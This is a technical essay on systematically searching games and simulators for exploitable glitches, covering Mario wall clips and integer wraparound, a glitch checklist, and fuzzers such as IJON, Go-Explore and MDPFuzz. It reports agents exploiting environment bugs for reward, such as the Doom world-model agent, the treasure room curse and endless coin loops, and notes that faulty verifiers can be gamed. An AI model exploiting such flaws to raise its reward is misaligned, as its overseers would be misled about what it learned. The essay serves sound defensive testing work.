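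Another of the 17 lets a player win a race in an impossible zero seconds. When Mario comes near a character called Koopa the Quick, the game prepares a race to a flagpole. If Mario is in the air, the clock doesn't start until he lands, so a player can fly from cannon to cannon and first touch the ground at the flagpole. An agent rewarded for fast races could not beat that time by running.

Players use similar tricks in the Zelda games. According to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Displacement Clip*, walls push the hero, Link, away whenever he comes within 34 units, so he has to move more than 34 units in a single frame to get inside one. Players can do this by making him pull out an item while carrying a pot, because he drops the pot and it pushes him into the wall. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Step Clip* describes how the collision checks stop briefly while Link climbs a short step.

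"Parallel universes" in Super Mario 64 come from converting a number to a smaller format. The game stores Mario's position as floating-point numbers, which can be extremely large. When it looks for a floor under him, it first cuts each coordinate down to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Anything outside that range wraps around. Ignoring fractions, the floor check replaces the true coordinate $x$ with

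$$x' = \big((x + 2^{15}) \bmod 2^{16}\big) - 2^{15}$$

At $x = 40{,}000$, far outside the level, this gives $40{,}000 - 65{,}536 = -25{,}536$. If the level has a floor at −25,536, Mario can also stand at 40,000, even though the level has no floor there. In effect, copies of the level's floors repeat every 65,536 units. Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* explains that walls and objects have no such copies, because the game checks for them using the full position.

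Mario has to move very fast to get there, because the game divides each frame's movement into four equal steps and cuts the movement short if a step ends out of bounds. To make all four steps, he has to cover 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 units in one frame. The game caps his forward speed, but players get around the cap with other glitches, such as one that lets him long-jump backward. Building up enough speed can take 12 hours.

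A related conversion can crash the game. To work out how far Mario leans while walking, the game multiplies his speed by 16,384 and converts the result to an integer. At a speed of about 131,000, the product passes $2^{31}$, which crashes the game on the Nintendo 64 but not on the Wii. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes could therefore find this bug on the Nintendo 64 and miss it on the Wii.

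The wall moonwalk in Super Mario Bros. comes from the way the game corrects overlaps. When Mario overlaps a wall, the game pushes him backward until he is out. This normally works because he is facing the wall. If he turns around just before he enters it, the game pushes him further in and out through the far side, which lets speedrunners skip whole sections. The fault is that the direction of the correction depends on which way Mario faces, which the player controls. Returning him to his last legal position would avoid this. In a simulator, any correction that depends on the agent's current action is similarly suspect, because the agent will trigger it with many different actions during training.

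### How players find glitches

Glitch hunters often work from other players' reports, but some of the reported glitches are practically impossible to recreate. Forward and colleagues mention a Super Mario 64 player who finished a level through a glitch that people attribute to a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the console's memory.

In the TASVideos forum thread *Your glitch discoveries*, players describe glitches they found. Many were accidents, but one contributor also hunted deliberately by making two things happen at once, such as dying while pausing, or talking to someone while reaching an exit. In Bubble Ghost, if the bubble bursts just as it reaches the exit, it reappears on the other side of the same room, because the game has already updated the entrance but not the room. Several players found glitches by pressing left and right together, which ordinary controllers prevent. In Beetlejuice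 for the NES, this can carry the character past a door. The designers of a training environment may likewise never have tried some action combinations that its interface allows.

Groups can search more systematically. *Why we glitch* (Meades, 2013) draws on 18 months of fieldwork among glitch hunters. In one session, players of a new Call of Duty expansion wanted to get outside the map, and they guessed that an exploding boss zombie might throw them over a low wall. One player kept the last ordinary zombie busy so that no new wave would arrive, while the others lured the boss into place. Between attempts, they jumped at barriers and rubbed their characters against walls, looking for spots where the characters stuck or popped upward. The first test took about twenty minutes and five restarts, and a later one revealed an invisible barrier above the wall. Meades gave up after three hours. Another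 hunter, working in parallel on a similar idea, found a usable ledge elsewhere on the map within three days of the expansion's release.

Speedrun.com's guide *Glitch Hunting* suggests checking whether a glitch would be useful before looking for a way to trigger it. A player who hopes to skip a boss by leaving the map can first edit the game to put the character outside, and see whether the skip works from there. If it doesn't, the player has no need to look for a way out. A tester can likewise write an illegal state directly into a simulator and see whether reward rises. If it does, the tester still has to find out whether an agent could reach that state.

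The Barrier Skip in The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker shows how long it can take to turn a chance report into a usable method. A magical barrier blocks the way to the final dungeon until the player has completed a series of long tasks. In August 2016 a runner posted a video of Link on the far side of it in the HD version, but it didn't show how Link got there. Kotaku reported that other players were skeptical until a second runner got through, and even then nobody could explain it. The following year the first runner did it again while using software that recorded controller inputs. According to Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning*, players used the data to work out a fairly reliable method of lining up with a nearby wall and sliding into the barrier at high speed.

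Players can't move that fast in the original GameCube version. Kotaku Australia later reported a different solution, in which the player fires so many arrows inside the castle that the game removes other objects, including the barrier, to make room for them. So at least two unrelated bugs let players get past the same obstacle. Anyone testing an environment can easily avoid the months lost between the first report and the explanation by saving the random seed and every action of every run.

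Crashes can lead to exploits too. In March 2025 a casual player posted a clip of the Japanese Super Mario Bros. 2 (1986) crashing in its last level. About two weeks later speedrunners recognized that the crash made the game look for code in the wrong part of memory, and within days they had turned it into a way to jump straight to the ending. According to a runner quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip* (2025), the game loads a long chain of fire into memory beyond the last object slot if the slots are full in a certain way. Doing this twice writes further out of bounds and usually crashes the game, but with extreme precision it can win. The trick saves only 10 to 15 seconds, and the first demonstration used preprogrammed inputs. Still, a developer who dismissed the original crash as a rare nuisance would have missed the exploit.

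Even random inputs can find some glitches. For *We Call This Controller Skip*, Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) built a program that generated random button presses for a practice version of the platform game Celeste. After a short series of runs, it rediscovered the spike jump, in which the player passes up through deadly spikes and then jumps off them. The program started each run at a place designed for practicing this trick, which made the search much easier. Cook and colleagues point out that rediscovering a known glitch is not the same as finding a new one.

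The closest data on how quickly glitch discoveries in a game slow down come from *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), which covers 1,731 world records in 25 speedrunning categories, or about 69 each. But players can also break records by playing better, so these are not counts of new glitches. The rest of the evidence is anecdotal. A speedrun on TASVideos achieved a long-sought shortcut in Super Mario 64 twenty years to the day after the game's US release. HotHardware's *Super Mario 64's Secret Door Is Finally Opened After 28 Years* reports that a player opened a supposedly one-way door by combining two known techniques. News sites naturally favor late finds over the many early ones. Still, the door example suggests that a glitch with no obvious use is worth recording, because someone may later combine it with another.

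### A checklist for a new simulator

Many of the codes in Forward and colleagues' study can be grouped by the test that would expose them. Six such groups cover 143 of the 237 glitches, or 60 percent:

| Where to look | 2D games (of 122) | Super Mario 64 (of 115) | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Resets and cleanup | 24 | 23 | Run the same seed and actions in a fresh process and again after a long, messy episode. The results should match. |
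| 2. Update order | 21 | 29 | Make two events happen in the same step, such as a fall and a goal. Move things just after the program has checked them. |
| 3. Boundaries | 4 | 16 | Push everything that moves into every wall, edge and corner, at many speeds. |
| 4. Numeric range | 9 | 5 | Set positions, speeds and counters to huge, negative and borderline values. |
| 5. Object limits | 8 | 1 | Create objects until one fails to appear or another disappears. |
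| 6. Error correction | 3 | 0 | Start the agent slightly inside a wall and try every kind of action. It should never come out on the far side. |

Resets come first because a single replay test can expose many reset faults, although update-order faults are slightly more common overall. The rest of the order follows the counts, which don't measure how much damage a glitch does. Object limits account for only nine glitches, but they caused both the GameCube Barrier Skip and the Super Mario Bros. 2 crash. If a simulator has a fixed maximum number of objects or contacts, that limit is worth testing earlier.

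Some known agent exploits fit the list well. In StarCraft II, a tester who pushed units over each edge of the area where agents could control them would probably have seen the built-in opponent take over at once, without guessing that an agent might exploit this. Box surfing in the hide-and-seek experiment is a looser match for update order, because the check for ground contact was missing rather than out of date.

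Testing resets, walls and object limits would not have revealed the uneven feet or the faulty survival reward in Walker2D. The Mario games have no close equivalent of a reward function, so a tester has to check the reward code separately.

For language models, the order of the list is also wrong. A math checker that accepts the first number anywhere in a response has an input-validation fault. These faults had become rare in games by Super Mario 64, but a console reads only a few buttons and a stick. A verifier has to process whatever text the model writes. The Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a taxonomy that security researchers designed for ordinary software, puts input validation first, which is probably the better place to start with verifiers.

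### How well the record predicts

A small test is to compare the same checklist, built only from the three earlier 2D games, with the glitches later found in Super Mario 64. Resets and update order were the top two entries in both, although they swapped places. Boundaries rose from fifth out of six to third, with four times as many glitches as in the three earlier games combined. A third dimension gives players many more ways around an obstacle. So resets and update order look like good places to start in any simulator, while the order of the other entries should depend on what is new about that simulator.

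Some of the difference between the games may come from how the researchers classified the glitches. One researcher initially classified those in the three 2D games, and another classified those in Super Mario 64. The 2D games have 14 glitches in two classes for faulty synchronization and none in the time-of-check class, while Super Mario 64 has 17 in the time-of-check class and none for synchronization. The two researchers may have used different names for similar faults. The team discussed the classifications until everyone agreed, which should have reduced this problem, but the broad groups are still more reliable than the narrow classes.

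The researchers also inferred causes from how the glitches look in play, although fans have reconstructed the source code of Super Mario 64. Such inferences can be incomplete. According to TASVideos, the player's steering affects which way Mario is ejected from a wall only while he is jumping. When he is standing, the direction depends on where his upper body is relative to the wall's left edge. A programmer who fixed only the case where Mario turns around might leave the standing case in place. The researchers also put 29 glitches in a catch-all class for situations the programmers hadn't planned for, which gives a tester little idea of where to look.

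The wiki's lists are also selective, because they contain only the glitches that players noticed and thought worth recording. Super Mario 64 may have the longest list partly because people have studied it closely. Speedrunners gain most from getting past locked doors and long detours, which probably inflates the number of boundary glitches. All four games come from Nintendo, and the first three share a programmer. The Zelda examples don't widen the sample much, because Nintendo made those games too. Glitch City's *List of glitches by programming or design category* sorts Pokémon glitches by programming error, but its editors say it is missing most glitches. The University of Bristol says that Forward's team has since moved on to Pokémon.

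A checklist drawn from old glitches will also be worst at finding new kinds of glitches. Cook and colleagues raise this problem for automated glitch-hunting competitions, where a set of known glitches may not test whether a program can find a new class. A tester should therefore start with the checklist but leave most of the time for a broader search.

Finally, speedrunners and agents benefit from different glitches. Speedrunners look for ways to save time, and their glitches often depend on pressing a button in exactly the right frame. An agent that acts 25 times a second in a game running at 60 frames a second can't do that reliably, so it couldn't use some famous glitches. Other glitches would matter much more to an agent. In Super Mario 64, a player can collect unlimited coins by destroying Bowser's fire, although the normal limit is 100. Forward and colleagues class this as correct but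 surprising behavior. It doesn't help a speedrunner finish faster, but an agent rewarded for every coin might keep collecting them indefinitely.

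## Choosing what the search counts as new

The broader search that follows the checklist needs a rule for which inputs to keep and build on. Ordinary fuzzers keep an input when it reaches new code. In simulators and games this rule soon stops helping, because a few episodes run almost every line of code.

### Why code coverage runs out

At every step, the walking robot's simulator applies the torques, finds the contacts, solves for the forces, moves the joints and computes the reward. One episode that ends in a fall and another that lasts until the time limit will cover most of the remaining code. After that, almost no input runs new code, so the fuzzer goes back to mutating its first few inputs blindly. A bug that appears only at a particular speed and angle is in lines that have already run thousands of times with other values.

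Many older games show a demonstration when nobody touches the controls. In *Taking the Scenic Route*, Zhan, Aytemiz and Smith (2019) point out that if the demonstration includes gameplay, the game typically runs almost all the same code as when somebody plays.

In *SandPuppy*, Paliath, Trickel and colleagues describe a maze program that reads one character per move. A handful of moves covers the code but leaves most of the maze unexplored. They also ran AFL, a fuzzer guided only by code coverage, on Super Mario Bros. for up to 200 hours per level. In the first level, the median of three runs got 69 percent of the way through.

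Line coverage can't show whether a search has reached a new situation in a learned simulator. This kind of simulator is a neural network trained to predict what a game or a physical system will do next, and it performs the same multiplications at every step. It can still have exploits. Dharna and colleagues recount how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a network that imitated the shooting game Doom. The agent learned to move so that the monsters never fired during some episodes, and when a fireball did begin to form, its movements made the fireball disappear. Movement doesn't have these effects in the real game. The fault lay in the network's predictions for situations unlike those in its training data, not in any line of code.

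### Variables chosen by a person or a program

The most direct remedy is to show the fuzzer some of the program's variables. IJON, an extension of AFL, does this with annotations that a person adds to the source code, usually one line each. RUB-SysSec's *IJON SPACE EXPLORER* lists several. With `IJON_SET(x)`, the fuzzer keeps an input if `x` takes a value that no earlier input produced. With `IJON_MAX(x)`, it keeps an input if `x` is higher than ever before, and with `IJON_MIN(x)`, if `x` is lower. Another version stores a separate maximum for each value of a second variable, for example the farthest right that a platform game's character has reached at each height.

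In the results that Paliath and colleagues compare, IJON finished 28 of the 32 Super Mario Bros. levels in at least one of three runs, while AFL alone finished four. But someone has to understand the program well enough to pick the variables, and picking too many leaves the fuzzer with too many inputs that lead nowhere. RUB-SysSec recommends running IJON alongside ordinary fuzzers, which can pick up its solutions and ignore the intermediate inputs it needed to reach them.

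SandPuppy chooses the variables automatically. It first fuzzes the program for an hour while recording every value that each integer variable takes, and then sorts the variables by how they behave:

- It ignores constants, variables that are only ever 0 or 1, and counters that always count over the same range.
- If a variable counts to different values in different runs, it keeps inputs that push the count higher.
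- If a variable seems to hold one of a fixed set of codes taken from the input, it keeps inputs that produce a new sequence of codes.
- If two variables change within six lines of each other and equally often, it treats them as a pair, such as a horizontal and a vertical position. It keeps inputs that produce a new combination, or a higher value of one for a given value of the other.

SandPuppy then builds several versions of the program, each tracking different variables, and fuzzes them in parallel while they exchange inputs. It found every variable that IJON's developers had picked by hand, including Mario's position, and it finished 30 of the 32 levels. However, recording the values slows fuzzing so much that the first hour accomplishes only as much as five to ten minutes of normal fuzzing, and the parallel stage ran on a cluster of 40 machines.

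Two of SandPuppy's shortcuts are a problem for testing environments. It looks only at integers, but physics simulators store positions and speeds as floating-point numbers. It also leaves out true-or-false flags, on the grounds that they usually decide which code runs and so already show up in code coverage. Many of the Mario glitches depend on a flag that is wrong for Mario's location, such as a climbing flag that stays on when there is no vine. Code coverage would record the climbing and the location separately, so the combination would not count as new.

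### Grids of visited cells

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, divide the game's states into cells and keep one example of each. They designed the method for Atari games in which reward is so rare that ordinary training gets nowhere, especially Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores rooms full of traps. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, favoring cells that the search has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new.
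2. Return to it by loading a saved copy of the game's state.
3. Take random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time.
4. For every cell reached on the way, save the state if the cell is new. If the cell is already in the archive, replace its saved state only if the new route has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

Loading a saved state instead of replaying the actions that led to it reduced the number of simulated steps at least tenfold. It also lets the search return directly to a hard-to-reach place without making a mistake on the way.

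Ecoffet and colleagues tried two kinds of cell. For the first, which needs no knowledge of the game, they shrank the screen to 11 by 8 gray pixels with eight levels of brightness and put screens in the same cell if their shrunken pictures matched. The second combines the character's position, in squares of 16 by 16 pixels, with the room, the level and the rooms where the character found the keys it is holding. With the shrunken pictures, 57 of 100 runs finished the first level within 1.2 billion frames, taking an average of 10.8 hours on a machine with 22 processor cores.

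The main difficulty is choosing the size of the cells. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) notes that the width, height and brightness levels of the shrunken picture need tuning for each game. If the cells are too small, the archive overflows. If they are too large, quite different states share a cell, and the search has to discard all but one of them. The paper suggests this is one reason so many runs failed to reach the second level.

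### One level, two grids

Suppose an invented platform level is 3,200 pixels wide and 240 high. The search records the character's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal speed from −8 to 8 whole pixels per frame, and a flag for whether it holds a key. A coarse grid uses 16-pixel squares and three speeds (left, still and right), while a fine grid uses single pixels and all 17 speeds:

$$200 \times 15 \times 3 \times 2 = 18{,}000 \qquad\qquad 3{,}200 \times 240 \times 17 \times 2 = 26{,}112{,}000$$

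The level has two bugs, and each can get the character into a locked vault of coins near the start. The first is a wall clip. The vault's wall should stop the character at $x = 200$, but a fast character can end a frame one pixel inside it, at 201. If the player turns around at that moment, the game pushes the character out on the far side. The second is a faulty reset. The vault's key lies at $x = 2{,}500$, and a character that dies in the same frame as it picks up the key restarts at the beginning still holding it.

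| | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 18,000 | 26,112,000 |
| If the search explores from a cell a million times | About 55 times per cell | At most 4 percent of cells, once each |
| Wall clip at 200 | Probably missed | Found |
| Key kept after death at 2,500 | Found | Probably missed |

On the coarse grid, positions 192 to 207 fall in the same column of squares. The search has already been next to the wall, so it discards the state one pixel inside, at 201. To get through, it has to enter the wall and turn around within a single burst of random actions. If each step succeeds once in 1,000 tries, doing both takes about a million tries. The fine grid keeps the state at 201, so the search needs only about 1,000 tries for each step, provided it keeps exploring from that state.

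The search with the fine grid misses the faulty reset because it never reaches the key. Without the key, each one-pixel-wide column has 240 × 17 = 4,080 cells, so a search that filled every column before moving on would be only 245 pixels into the level after a million cells. This is a worst case, since many cells lie inside solid ground and most searches favor the frontier, but even ten times that distance would fall just short of the key. The coarse search reaches the key easily. When the character then reappears at the start with the key, the search counts this as a new cell and keeps the state.

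A tester can often catch both bugs by adding a variable to the coarse grid instead of making the squares smaller. Recording how deep the character is inside a wall, as 0, 1, 2 to 3, or 4 or more pixels, raises the total to only 72,000 cells and makes the first step of the clip count as new. For speed, tracking the maximum works well. The coarse grid treats all rightward speeds as the same, so the search would miss a bug that lets the character go slightly faster each time. One extra slot for the highest speed so far would keep each gain.

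Neither grid would help with object limits, because neither records how many objects are in the level. What a grid records therefore matters at least as much as the size of its cells.

The size of the fuzzer's coverage map also limits how many cells it can tell apart. AFL's map has 65,536 entries by default, which is too few for the fine grid. Even the coarse cells can share entries. If all 18,000 were assigned to entries at random, about one in eight would land on an entry already in use, and the fuzzer would treat it as already seen.

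### Scoring how familiar a state is

Grids become impractical when a state has many numbers. Ten cells along each of 20 dimensions would give $10^{20}$ cells. A density model avoids the grid by estimating how likely each state is, given those seen so far. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for trained agents, applies this idea to whole sequences of states. In general form, such a rule keeps a sequence $s_0, \dots, s_T$ if its average surprise is above a threshold $\kappa$:

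$$-\frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)\Big] > \kappa$$

This can identify an episode in which ordinary states occur in an unusual order. For example, a character may often stand on either side of a wall, but it should never switch sides between consecutive frames.

But averaging can hide such a moment. Suppose each of the 100 steps in a normal episode has a probability of one half. Ignoring the starting state, the average surprise is 0.69. If one step has a probability of one in a million instead, the average rises only to 0.82, and harmless variation between episodes could easily be larger than that increase. For glitches that happen in a single frame, it makes more sense to score the most surprising step or to average over a short window. The model also has to be fitted, then updated as the search goes on. If it is too smooth, it will assign too high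 a probability to a rare combination because common ones lie close to it.

In a learned simulator, the tester could fit the density model to the simulator's training data. Ha and Schmidhuber thought their agent usually succeeded by going to places where the network was wrong because it had little training data there. A low-density state would then be both new to the search and a likely place for a false prediction.

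*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) uses a learned measure of novelty in place of a density. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The measure is the second network's prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as similar ones recur. The search runs many copies of the game at once, each taking between 3 and 20 random steps at a time. When a copy fails, for instance by losing a life, it restarts from the state of the surviving copy with the highest score, and the prediction error breaks ties. When the researchers replaced the error with a random choice among the survivors, the search didn't finish even the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

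This method needs no cells, but it has to train a network throughout the search. It also deletes saved states once no running copy descends from them. That saves memory, but a tester would want to log the actions separately, since the deleted branches may include the one with the bug.

Zhan and colleagues measure distance instead. They train a network to predict the contents of the game's memory from the screen, and use 256 numbers from its middle layer to summarize the situation. The search picks a random point in this 256-dimensional space, loads the saved state nearest to it, holds a random action for half a second, and saves the resulting state. Other methods use a rule to decide which states to keep, but this search keeps them all and favors new situations through its choice of where to continue. A state with few neighbors is the nearest to more of the random points, so the search continues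 more often from thinly explored regions.

### Describing whole episodes

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed, looks at what the agent did over a whole episode. The tester defines a behavior descriptor, a short list of numbers that sums up the episode, such as where the agent ended up. The novelty of a descriptor $b$ is its average distance to the $k$ most similar ones, $b_1, \dots, b_k$:

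$$\rho(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert b - b_i \rVert$$

A common version of novelty search summarizes each episode in a few numbers, called a descriptor, and keeps the behavior if its novelty score is above a threshold. A related method, MAP-Elites, divides the space of possible descriptors into cells and keeps the best-scoring behavior in each. Both methods use little memory because descriptors are short even for long episodes, but they need a full episode for each entry and miss any difference that the descriptor leaves out.

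Batra and colleagues used this kind of search when they removed the height limit from their simulated humanoid. Their descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground. Dividing each foot's share into ten steps would give only 100 cells. The robot that glided on its hips filled the corner where both shares are close to 0, which was supposed to stay empty. Dharna and colleagues mention a similar earlier result from MAP-Elites, in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without putting its feet down.

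The researchers believed certain cells were impossible, and testers can make use of such beliefs. Anyone who sets up a descriptor can mark these cells in advance and inspect whatever turns up in them, so the search also provides part of the oracle. The height limit also shows how a rule that ends episodes early can keep a search out of part of the environment. Turning off the limit during testing reveals the behavior it has been preventing, though an agent trained with the limit in place could not use that behavior.

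### Glitches that these searches found

IJON's fuzzer sometimes got Mario out of pits with the wall jump glitch, but it never finished level 2-1, which its developers thought might be impossible. Paliath and colleagues, whose search also got stuck there, explain that changes to the game for the experiment had stopped Mario from using a spring. *Nyx-Net* (2021) repeated IJON's experiment with a fuzzer that saves the game's state partway through an input, so it can retry a difficult jump without replaying the level. At its most aggressive setting, it was 11 times as fast as IJON on average. In two of its three configurations, it finished 2-1 by using a wall jump where the normal route had failed. The faster search had many more tries at the glitch than IJON did.

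Antithesis, a company that sells automated software testing, used its search to finish Super Mario Bros. in about 45 minutes on an ordinary workstation processor from around 2018. The only hints were the memory locations of Mario's horizontal position, his vertical position and the current level. The search also reached the Minus World, a famous glitched level. Nintendo Wire explains that players get there by passing through a wall and entering a pipe that they shouldn't be able to use yet. The search had no information about walls or pipes, but reaching the Minus World changes the current level, which was one of its three variables. With the same settings on a fan-made set of very hard levels, the search found another bug but eventually got stuck.

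For the spaceship game Gradius, an even simpler rule was enough. The screen scrolls by itself, so a ship that stays alive will reach the end. Antithesis first gave the search a detailed description of upgrades, weapons and positions, then deleted nearly all of it. The remaining rule was to maximize the time since the console was switched on, as long as the game was in single-player mode, was not paused and had never shown the death animation. The search used most of the ship's upgrades for speed and flew it through walls.

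The condition about the death animation was necessary because the game subtracts a life only after the animation ends. A search that checked only the number of lives would keep many states in which the ship was already lost. Testers of walking robots could have the same problem with a robot that is falling but hasn't yet dropped below the height limit.

Searches in Montezuma's Revenge have found bugs in both the game and the code around it. Go-Explore found the "treasure room curse", a sequence of actions that lets the player stay in a room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level, the highest-scoring route used it. Mhammedi and Cohan found a previously undocumented bug. If the player jumps from a rope and touches the platform of a rolling skull while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points as if the player had used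 it. The key in the first room comes back after a while, so the player can repeat this forever.

Their search always continues from the highest score, so it would have stayed in this loop after finding it. They added a check that compares a small patch of the screen with stored pictures of the room and looks for the jump in the last four frames. If the game awards points when both match, the search treats that copy of the game as dead. A tester who lets reward guide the search will need to add a similar check after each find, or the search will stay on the first good exploit and miss the rest.

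*First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, describes two faults in the software that turns Atari games into training environments. When the score passed a million, it rolled over to zero, and the software reported the drop as a reward of −1 million. No earlier method had scored high enough to trigger this. The software also stopped players on their last life from advancing to the next level, which the original game allows. Both faults reduce reward, so training would tend to steer an agent away from them without anyone learning why. A search that keeps states because they are new can still run into them.

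### When noise counts as new

Whidden's agent for Pokémon Red, one of the cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, shows how a reward for new screens can stop an agent from exploring. To encourage exploration, Whidden stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen, and rewarded it at each step if the current screen had no close match among them. This worked at first, and the agent quickly left its starting room. Then it got stuck in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking around. Their movements kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn a steady reward by standing there and watching.

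Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the idea that an agent rewarded for new sights would sit in front of a television showing static. If ten objects on a screen each cycle independently through four pictures, a single spot has $4^{10}$, or about a million, different screens. A fuzzer that treated each screen as new would fill its corpus with copies of the same place and spend most of its time mutating them, even though it gets no reward for novelty.

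Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. In a search for bugs, this has the same disadvantage as a coarser grid, because a character moving one pixel into a wall changes the screen even less than a flower's animation does. Recording positions instead of pixels excludes the flowers without missing such small movements. But the problem returns if the recorded variables also include something that changes by itself, such as a random seed or a frame counter. Dharna and colleagues similarly warn that more abstract observations may only move the problem to a higher level.

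As a quick precaution, the tester can run the environment for a few thousand steps with an agent that does nothing, and count how many states the rule would keep. If the number keeps growing, the tester should find out which variable is causing the growth before starting the real search. Deleting that variable isn't always safe, because some bugs appear only after a program has run for long enough. Antithesis gives the example of Windows 95, which crashed after 49.7 days because it counted milliseconds in a 32-bit number. Grouping such a counter's values by powers of two keeps it in the search but reduces its values to 33 cells, and an idle program reaches new cells more and more slowly.

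No rule of this kind helps when a search can't make partial progress toward a bug. Antithesis once had a text converter that failed on exactly one of the 1,114,112 possible character codes. An input that was off by one looked no different from any other, so there was no partial progress to guide a search, but trying every code would have taken about a second.

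## Searching simulators and games

Once a tester has an oracle and a rule for what counts as new, the search itself is short. It is the fuzzing loop with saved states in place of files:

```
put some starting states in the archive
until the budget runs out:
    pick an entry from the archive and load its saved state
    for the next few hundred steps:
        choose an action (random, from a mutated recording, or from a trained policy)
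        take it, and log the action and the reward
        if the oracle fires, set the run aside
        if the state is new or the reward is a record, add the state to the archive
replay each run that was set aside, starting from an ordinary reset
```

The tester can mutate both the configuration that sets up an episode (for example, the terrain or the positions of other cars) and the sequence of actions the agent then takes.

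Changing isolated actions rarely causes a failure when a competent policy chooses the rest. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) forced a trained driving agent's steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames of a ten-second drive. With one frame in 100 changed, none of 1,000 drives ended in a collision. With half the frames changed, only 11.5 percent did, because the agent kept correcting itself. The later actions in a recording don't adjust to a change, so a jump that comes one frame late can send the character into the next pit. It therefore makes sense to load a saved state and mutate whole stretches of input within only the next second or so, for example by holding a button longer, delaying a press by a frame, or pasting in part of another recording.

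The replay at the end guards against mistakes in the search program. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) found such a mistake in the original MDPFuzz code. For one of its test games, the program stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The states changed as the tests ran, so the pool filled with final states. A saved state that leaves out a timer or the random seed can also produce a situation that no agent could reach. If a find disappears when the tester replays it from a reset, the saving code may be at fault.

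Human play can supply good starting states for a search. In *Analysis of Incremental Design Changes in Video Games with Automatic Exploration*, Chang (2022) tested an automatic search on a Zelda game. The search stalled because it couldn't find the door of a dungeon. When it started from states saved during a person's play, it reached far more of the map than a human tester did in the same time. Too few saved states gave the search few places to start, and with too many it covered little more than the person had.

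### Random play, mutation and training

The locked vault in the invented platform level shows how the three ways of choosing actions differ. Random play that always starts beside the wall needs about a million tries to find the wall clip, while a mutation fuzzer that saves the half-finished attempt needs about 2,000. Training an agent may take as long as random play, because reward gives it no guidance until an episode happens to reach the coins.

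Training is therefore good at finding exploits that give a little reward at every step, but poor at finding those whose reward comes only at the end. Unlike the other two methods, it also shows whether an agent would learn the exploit.

A policy can also be learned by imitation. Chang trained a network to predict which buttons a person would press in a given situation. In Super Mario World, the network explored more than the person had, in far less time, and did better alone than when combined with tree search. However, every method tested got stuck on drastically redesigned versions of the level. A network trained this way is also likely to neglect actions the person thought weren't worth trying, so it is better suited to reaching distant places than to testing what happens there.

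### How fuzzers for trained agents choose inputs

The existing fuzzers for reinforcement learning mostly test the agent, so they keep the policy fixed and mutate the starting configuration.

MDPFuzz begins by sampling configurations and measuring how sensitive each one is. It runs the agent from a configuration $s$ and again from a slightly altered copy, and takes the difference in total reward:

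$$\text{sensitivity}(s) = |R(s) - R(s + \Delta s)|$$

MDPFuzz then picks configurations with probability proportional to their sensitivity, mutates them and runs the agent. If the agent crashes, it reports the mutated configuration. Otherwise, it keeps that configuration if the agent earned less reward than it did before the mutation, or if the density model rates the sequence of states as unfamiliar.

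CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, combines three quantities into one score:

$$E(s) = e^{-\alpha R} + e^{\beta N} + \gamma D$$

$R$ is the agent's total reward, and configurations where the agent does badly score higher. $N$ is novelty, the same kind of prediction error that guided Mhammedi and Cohan's search, averaged over the episode. $D$ is the distance between the final states of two runs whose starts differ slightly. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights, and CureFuzz picks configurations in proportion to their scores.

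SeqDivFuzz saves time by ending episodes early. As an episode runs, a neural network compares its states so far with stored reference sequences, and a vote decides whether the episode is too similar to them to be worth finishing. *Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that instead stops episodes when a model predicts they will end without a failure. In four test setups, this method found 16.7 to 54.5 percent more failures in the same time than the most recent previous method.

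Early stopping is riskier in a search for environment bugs, because a run that ends with a character slipping through a wall can look ordinary until the last few frames. A tester who wants the speed could let a random tenth of the episodes marked for stopping run to the end and count how many bugs they reveal.

### Five fuzzers against random testing

Kang and colleagues compared these three fuzzers with two others, G-Model and QDFuzz, and with random testing. G-Model generates unusual configurations with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. QDFuzz works like MAP-Elites and looks for failures that differ in behavior. The researchers ran each method for 12 hours per environment on the same hardware and repeated every experiment five times.

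The three environments differ greatly in difficulty. In MountainCar, a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill within 200 steps. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain, and the fuzzers mutate 15 numbers. In the driving simulator CARLA, the fuzzers mutate 63 numbers. The agents were fairly robust, failing in 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 percent of random tests. Two crashes counted as different if the starting state or the trajectory differed.

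| Method | MountainCar: crashes (tests) | BipedalWalker: crashes (tests) | CARLA: crashes (tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 (626,885) | 8,026 (444,764) | 157 (2,377) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (446,376) | 11,945 (359,301) | 291 (1,909) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (86,480) | 1,000 (87,379) | 140 (2,217) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (247,001) | 1,050 (100,906) | 188 (2,380) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (86,868) | 97 (7,413) | 77 (2,067) |
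| QDFuzz | 5,455 (453,012) | 7,330 (131,919) | 195 (2,175) |
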